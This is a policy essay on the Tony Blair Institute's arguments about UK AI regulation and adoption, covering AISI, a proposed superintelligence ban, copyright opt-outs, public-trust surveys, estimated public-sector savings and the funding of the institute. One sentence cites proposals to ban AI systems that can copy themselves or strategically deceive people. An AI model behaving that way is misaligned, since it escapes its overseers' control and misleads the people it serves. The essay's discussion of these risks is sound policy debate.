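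Some supporters of adoption also think AISI is too narrow, but for the opposite reason. When the government renamed it in February 2025, Ayesha Bhatti argued in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (Center for Data Innovation, 2025) that it should have become an "AI Solutions Institute" that spreads good practice in using AI. Many other public bodies could spread good practice, but very few could test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, so it makes sense for AISI to concentrate on that testing, provided somebody else has the money and skill to test the products.

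The government has followed TBI's advice only in part. When asked in October 2025 whether AISI would gain binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). But AISI has not become independent, and in September 2026 speakers at an event in Parliament were still asking for it to have a statutory footing, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*.

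### Whether developers need binding law now

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP behind the proposed ban on superintelligence, wants much more than independence for AISI. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), he argued that the promised AI bill should make it illegal to pursue superintelligence, with AISI as the likely regulator. He supports rapid adoption and thinks it is compatible with the ban, because a law aimed only at the most powerful systems would leave companies free to build specialised tools. He has also proposed a "kill-switch" amendment to the cyber bill, as he explains in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*.

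Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drew up, has little chance of passing. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that private members' bills very rarely become law. A ban would also be hard to write, since Parliament would have to define a system that nobody has built and identify it before it exists. Sobel's position does overlap with the Blair-Hague paper, in which Blair and Hague said governments should discuss international bans on some AI abilities, including the ability to copy itself or strategically deceive people.

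TBI's main reply in 2024 was that a hurried law might lock in the wrong rules. The Commons Library briefing by Rough (2026), *AI safety*, confirms that experts still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them. The competing thresholds for computation and cost show how easily a law could set the wrong threshold. This is a reason to keep technical details out of an act of Parliament, but not a reason to reject a basic duty to give AISI access or report serious incidents. The act could leave the details to regulations, which is roughly the approach proposed for the bill in 2024.

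In its 2024 paper, TBI suggested early 2025, only a few months later, as the ideal time to introduce a frontier bill. By 2025 TBI was warning about restrictive bills, but the 2024 paper is poor support for having no frontier bill at the end of 2026.

Britain's weak bargaining position is a better reason for caution. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC in December 2026 that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). The 2024 authors had argued that slowing a model's release only in Britain would do little for safety. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues for global guardrails but says Britain needs the support of the United States and China.

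All this makes it risky for Britain to try to block a major model alone, but it is a less convincing argument against a duty to report incidents, which would cost a large developer very little compared with giving up a market of nearly 70 million people. Britain also has data that developers want. Blair and Hague suggested offering companies public data as a reward for cooperating with Sentinel on safety. When Wain proposed trading NHS data in June 2026, he asked only for access to the models in return.

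## The case against rules that slow adoption

Besides Britain's weak bargaining position, the Tony Blair Institute has an economic reason for caution about AI law. In *Ensuring a Whole-of-Government Approach to Delivering UK AI Opportunities*, a commentary from shortly before April 2025, it argued that developers and investors would go elsewhere if the rules were too restrictive. Britain would then adopt less AI and miss out on economic growth, influence over the technology and better public services.

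Each step is plausible, but TBI offered little evidence for any of them. The commentary was about data and copyright, so using it to argue against safety rules also requires a further argument.

### Whether strict rules reduce adoption

TBI wrote the commentary while Parliament was debating the Data (Use and Access) Bill. Some of the proposed amendments would have made AI developers disclose what they trained their models on. TBI accepted that developers should disclose something, much as food producers list their ingredients, but thought these amendments went too far because a company might have to reveal trade secrets. It also thought that start-ups and university researchers would struggle to comply, while big technology companies could afford to.

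These are reasonable predictions, but TBI did not name a company that had left Britain over such rules or estimate how much investment they would cost. *Copyright and AI in the UK* (Kretschmer, Meletti and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar general picture, describing countries as taking part in "a form of regulatory competition" over AI and copyright. That suggests governments expect rules to affect where companies go, but it doesn't show that rules have this effect. TBI's *Rebooting Copyright*, published that April, gives several reasons why so little AI training happens in Britain. Many developers mention copyright, but they also lack computing power and skilled people, and energy is expensive.

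The claim that rules on developing AI also slow its adoption is weaker. A British hospital can use an American model whatever the rules are for training one in Britain. The best argument against the claim comes from Wain's own playbook, where he says Britain should apply AI and not build a frontier model in isolation. If he is right, Britain could lose frontier training altogether and still do well at adoption.

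TBI's partial answer is that British organisations often adapt foreign models to local needs and have to know whether they may lawfully use the data. The existing copyright exception for non-commercial research is little help to the NHS, which often works with private suppliers. This is a good argument for clearer rules on adapting models, but it has little to do with frontier developers leaving the country.

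Rules can reduce adoption more directly if they apply to models trained abroad. TBI warned that the amendments would cover such models and might ban ChatGPT by accident. There is some evidence that regulation can reduce adoption in this way. Meta launched its AI assistant in Britain in October 2024 but did not bring it to the European Union until March 2025, after objections from the Irish data protection regulator. A five-month delay reduces adoption, but much less than a ban would. TBI also claimed that the EU's copyright rules amount to "an import ban on most frontier-AI models", but Europeans have kept using ChatGPT and its rivals.

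Parliament passed the bill in June 2025 without the disclosure amendments, but it did not relax copyright law either. The copyright restrictions may well have discouraged companies from training models in Britain, but they did not stop the public from adopting AI quickly. In a survey TBI commissioned that summer, more than half of adults said they had used generative AI in the past year.

TBI's argument is even harder to apply to the safety duties that MPs have asked for. A developer that reported a serious incident to AISI would not have to publish its training data, and a British hospital could keep using its model. TBI's economic case counts much more against a power to block releases, which could keep a useful model out of the country.

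### The copyright dispute of 2025

TBI made its argument in most detail on copyright. Since 2014 British law has let researchers copy works for computer analysis for non-commercial purposes. Another exception allows temporary copies with no "independent economic significance", such as those a computer makes when someone reads a web page. It is unclear whether this exception covers AI training. In December 2024 the government proposed letting companies train commercial models on any work they could lawfully access, unless the rights holder opted out.

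TBI backed the proposal, arguing that a model learns from public material much as a person does. Someone who reads the news and uses what they learn at work owes the newspaper nothing extra, and Tracey Emin did not have to pay Louise Bourgeois for inspiring her. TBI agreed that a model should not reproduce a protected work without a licence, but it thought the law should control a model's output more tightly than the material it learns from.

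Much of the paper is about making the opt-out work. Websites use a robots.txt file to tell automated crawlers which pages to avoid. A site owner can block a named crawler but cannot allow search engines while refusing AI training in general. The file also does not protect a copy of the work on somebody else's site. TBI wanted a new international standard that would let owners refuse particular uses. Developers would have to check for opt-outs every time they trained a model, and search registries to see whether the owner of a copied work had opted out elsewhere. Regulators might inspect developers' code in private to confirm that they had done so.

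Music Business Worldwide's *Tony Blair's institute just published an AI report* said that TBI wanted the UK to "rip up copyright law". That was an exaggeration, since TBI wanted to add duties for developers as well as remove a restriction, but it fairly reflects what was at stake for musicians. The law would have assumed their permission instead of requiring developers to ask for it, and artists would have had to find out about the opt-out system and use it correctly to keep the control they believed they already had.

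TBI's comparison with human learning does not answer this, because Emin could not produce thousands of works in an afternoon to compete with Bourgeois. TBI accepted that AI can make good artistic work far faster and more cheaply than people can, and that developers had used artists' work without acknowledging or paying them. It replied that artists have adapted to photography and sampling, and would do better with training and new business models than with stricter copyright. That may be true of artists as a group over several decades, but it does little to help an illustrator who is losing commissions now.

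In ai@cam's *AI, copyright and productivity in the creative industries*, Cambridge researchers urged the government not to create a copyright exception, with or without an opt-out, until it had a robust analysis of the effect on those industries. TBI could not easily object, because it agreed that the effect was uncertain. TBI also admitted that the proposal might be unlawful. The Berne Convention, the main international treaty on copyright, limits exceptions that interfere with the normal use of a work. It also bars countries from requiring formalities before an author can claim copyright, and a court might treat an opt-out as a formality.

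TBI suggested paying the creative industries through a levy on broadband and mobile contracts, partly to reduce that legal risk. A rate of 0.44 per cent would raise about £200 million a year and cost a typical customer about 31p a month. Some of the money would fund a new Centre for AI and Creative Industries. TBI chose not to tax AI companies because that might put off start-ups and anger the United States. British households would therefore compensate British artists for the use of their work by mostly American companies. TBI defended this by arguing that consumers benefit from AI too, but it had no data on whether people who spend more on broadband use more AI.

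The same worry about Washington led to the paper's most controversial passage. TBI warned that without similar rules in the United States, Britain would find it hard to enforce strict copyright laws "without straining the transatlantic relationship". Milmo (2025) reported this in the Guardian article *Blair thinktank says UK must relax AI policy or risk US ties* on 2 April, the day the United States was due to announce tariffs on British goods. The warning was realistic about power, but it has no bearing on whether artists deserve payment. American law was also less settled than the warning implied. TBI itself mentions in the paper that Thomson Reuters had just won a case there against a competitor that trained AI on its material.

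TBI did not get its exception. Breese reported that by September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was arguing against passing a safety bill by citing the copyright obstacle that TBI had wanted to remove.

### Whether distrust calls for regulation or persuasion

TBI also sees public distrust as an obstacle to adoption. Its paper *What the UK Thinks About AI* (September 2025) is based on an Ipsos survey of 3,727 people aged 16 and over, carried out from 30 May to 4 June. Ipsos recruits its panel through random postal invitations and gives devices and data to people who are not online. This matters in a survey about technology because an ordinary online poll leaves out many of the people least likely to use it. Wain is not one of the paper's eight authors, but Jo Puddick, his co-author on the digital ID paper, is one.

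The results were awkward for a government promoting AI. More people saw it mainly as a risk to the economy (39 per cent) than mainly as an opportunity (20 per cent), and 59 per cent saw it as a risk to national security. When asked what put them off generative AI, 38 per cent said they did not trust what it produced, 32 per cent mentioned privacy, 28 per cent ethics and only 15 per cent cost.

People who used AI were much more positive about it. Among those in work, 26 per cent of weekly users saw it as a risk to society, compared with 56 per cent of those who had not used it in the past year. The gap remained when TBI controlled for age, income, education and other characteristics. TBI admits that the causation could run in either direction, since people who like AI are more likely to try it. The survey therefore does not show that getting people to use AI would make them more positive about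 it.

It also doesn't show that distrust of AI companies or the government is the main barrier. The most common complaint was that the answers might be wrong, and in mid-2025 people often had good reason to doubt them. Younger people made this complaint more often than older people, even though they were keener on AI overall, so it may have led many of them to check the answers rather than avoid AI. Better models are the main remedy for unreliable answers, and a new law or a publicity campaign would do little to help.

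The paper's evidence on wider fears about AI favours regulation. TBI cites a separate late-2024 survey of 3,513 British adults by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which more than 70 per cent said stricter laws would make them more comfortable with AI. That was about ten points higher than two years earlier. An Ipsos poll of 30 countries also found that people were more excited about AI where they trusted their government to regulate it. TBI acknowledges that this evidence counts against the idea that regulation and adoption conflict. The evidence is not conclusive, because countries differ in many other ways, and people who say a law would reassure them may not act differently once it is passed.

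TBI recommends both regulation and persuasion. It wants better-funded regulators, certification for high-risk uses, clear rules on who is liable for harm, and public reports on how well government AI systems work. It opposes a single "all-encompassing" AI bill, arguing that copyright and public safety need separate treatment. That position would still allow a narrow bill on frontier models, and TBI mentions the government's plans for those models in its paper without objecting.

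The persuasion would include open days, televised lectures and a national discovery centre. Ministers would talk less about growth and more about uses people like. In an earlier Ipsos survey, 66 per cent were comfortable with AI analysing traffic to cut journey times, but only 10 per cent with AI targeting political advertising. *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust* (Margetts and Mökander, 2025) quotes Mökander as arguing that governments have "a legitimate role" in building healthy attitudes to AI. But TBI also says that marketing alone will not work and that the systems must deserve trust.

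Two of TBI's examples show how easily persuasion can go wrong. TBI suggests that ministers celebrate British successes such as Babylon Health's partnerships with the NHS, but Babylon had already collapsed in 2023. TBI also warns about poor oversight by citing SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud, which it blames for wrongly accusing about 26,000 people. That figure comes from a different Dutch scandal, over childcare benefits. A court stopped SyRI because the law behind it did not protect privacy well enough. Both Dutch cases still support TBI's point that a badly supervised system can damage trust for years, but they are a better argument for strong regulators than for open days.

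### How much adoption would save

If AI brings large benefits, even a rule that delays it slightly means losing a lot. TBI's case against such rules therefore depends heavily on its estimates of what adoption is worth. In May 2024 it published *Governing in the age of AI*, a plan for government, with Faculty, a British company that sells AI to public bodies. In it, Blair and Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, wrote that investing in AI was mostly "low-risk, high-reward" and that its benefits would far exceed its costs. Warner had a commercial interest in governments agreeing with him.

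The best-known figures come from a second paper, *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce*, which TBI released that July. It estimated that AI could help with more than 40 per cent of public-sector tasks and save about a fifth of workers' time, worth close to £40 billion a year. The researchers took nearly 20,000 work tasks from an American database. They used GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT, to judge which tasks AI could do and how much time it would save, then applied the results to British public-sector jobs.

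The linguist Emily Bender ridiculed the method, telling 404 Media that TBI might as well have consulted a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. That comparison goes too far. Rating thousands of tasks by hand is slow, and experts disagree about them too. Researchers at OpenAI had found in 2023 that GPT-4's ratings of similar tasks agreed reasonably well with people's. But both sets of ratings are guesses, which could both be wrong even where they agree, and neither measures the time saved in a real hospital or council office.

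In May 2024, the Tony Blair Institute's (TBI) *Governing in the Age of AI* described the latest systems as "matching humans for quality". That was generous then but is much closer to the truth now, and AI has improved so much that TBI may have underestimated how many tasks it can do. The bigger problem is turning the time saved into money. If AI saves a nurse an hour a day, the NHS can treat more patients or employ fewer nurses, but it does not automatically receive more money. The saving also shrinks if staff have to check the results, and they often should. TBI's trust paper cites research by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which two-thirds of employees admitted relying on AI output without verifying it, and more than half had made mistakes at work because of AI.

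The £40 billion is best read as a rough estimate of what might be possible after years of investment and reorganisation, not as the annual cost of regulating AI. Most of what keeps the NHS from its share of the money, such as old computers and scattered records, would remain even if Parliament never passed another AI law.

### Larry Ellison's money

TBI's critics attribute its enthusiasm to its funding from the technology industry. An investigation by Lighthouse Reports and the New Statesman in September 2025 found that Larry Ellison's foundation had given TBI $130 million between 2021 and 2023 and had since pledged another $218 million. Ellison co-founded Oracle, which sells databases and cloud computing to governments, including Britain's. Several of the ideas TBI promotes, such as linking public records and putting more services online, would create business for companies like Oracle.

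TBI replies that it is independent of its donors and does not work in Oracle's commercial interest. Blair's history gives this some support. His government passed a law on identity cards in 2006, long before Ellison's large donations, and for most of his career he has believed in using technology to reform the state. Ellison may have given money to someone who already agreed with him.

But money can affect what a think tank does without changing anyone's mind. TBI can afford to publish a great deal about adoption and to employ people who promote it in dozens of countries, which an artists' union or a privacy group cannot match. The donations do not make TBI's arguments wrong, and the copyright paper contains enough about its own difficulties to help its opponents. But the donations are a good reason to want independent checks on figures such as the £40 billion, which outsiders cannot easily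 verify.

### The "techlash" of 2026

By autumn 2026 the public mood TBI was arguing against had grown much stronger. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI backed calls to "pace" frontier AI development. On 21 September TBI published reports urging governments to resist this pressure. *Tony Blair warns leaders to resist growing AI 'techlash'* (Koopman, 2026) reports Blair's warning that countries which fail to absorb major technologies suffer "profound and compounding disadvantage". He wrote that governments could not protect themselves from AI by ignoring it.

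This was a good answer to anyone who wanted Britain to ignore AI, but the heads of the laboratories wanted to control how fast companies build more powerful models. A government could support that and still put existing models into every hospital and job centre. TBI's own division between frontier oversight and everyday adoption makes the two easy to combine. Blair's warning about slow adoption is therefore a poor reason to reject slower development of frontier models, unless future models would bring benefits that today's cannot.

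The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) attached a safety condition. Koopman reports that it called for a much bigger system of independent testing and assurance, and wanted neither a free pass for AI companies nor a sudden halt. TBI's *Shaping policy & debate* lists a paper called *AI-Assurance Ecosystems*, whose subtitle includes the phrase "Confident Adoption of Safe AI". TBI's summary lists safe deployment, trust and economic growth as benefits of assurance. The companion paper on government, *Leading in the Age of AI*, is about how to build an "AI-enabled state". Its summary calls for a stronger centre to drive technological change and does not mention safety. Another 2026 paper, on health systems, argues that governments should change how they think about risk and warns of the danger of standing still.

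The emphasis was different in 2023. In *Gov'ts must take steps to harness AI*, published in the Jamaica Observer that October, TBI wrote that there could be "no trade-off between AI safety and progress" and that countries needed both. That summer, Blair and William Hague wanted Britain and its allies to push for a United Nations framework of urgent safeguards, according to The Independent's *UK should set up 'national lab' to become world leader in AI*. They were also willing to discuss a coordinated slowdown. They were already enthusiastic about adoption, and TBI still wants independent testing. But in 2023 Blair presented extreme risk as a reason for governments to act, while by September 2026 he was mainly warning them about what they would lose by holding back. That same month, two of the leading developers came to accept the idea of pacing frontier AI development.
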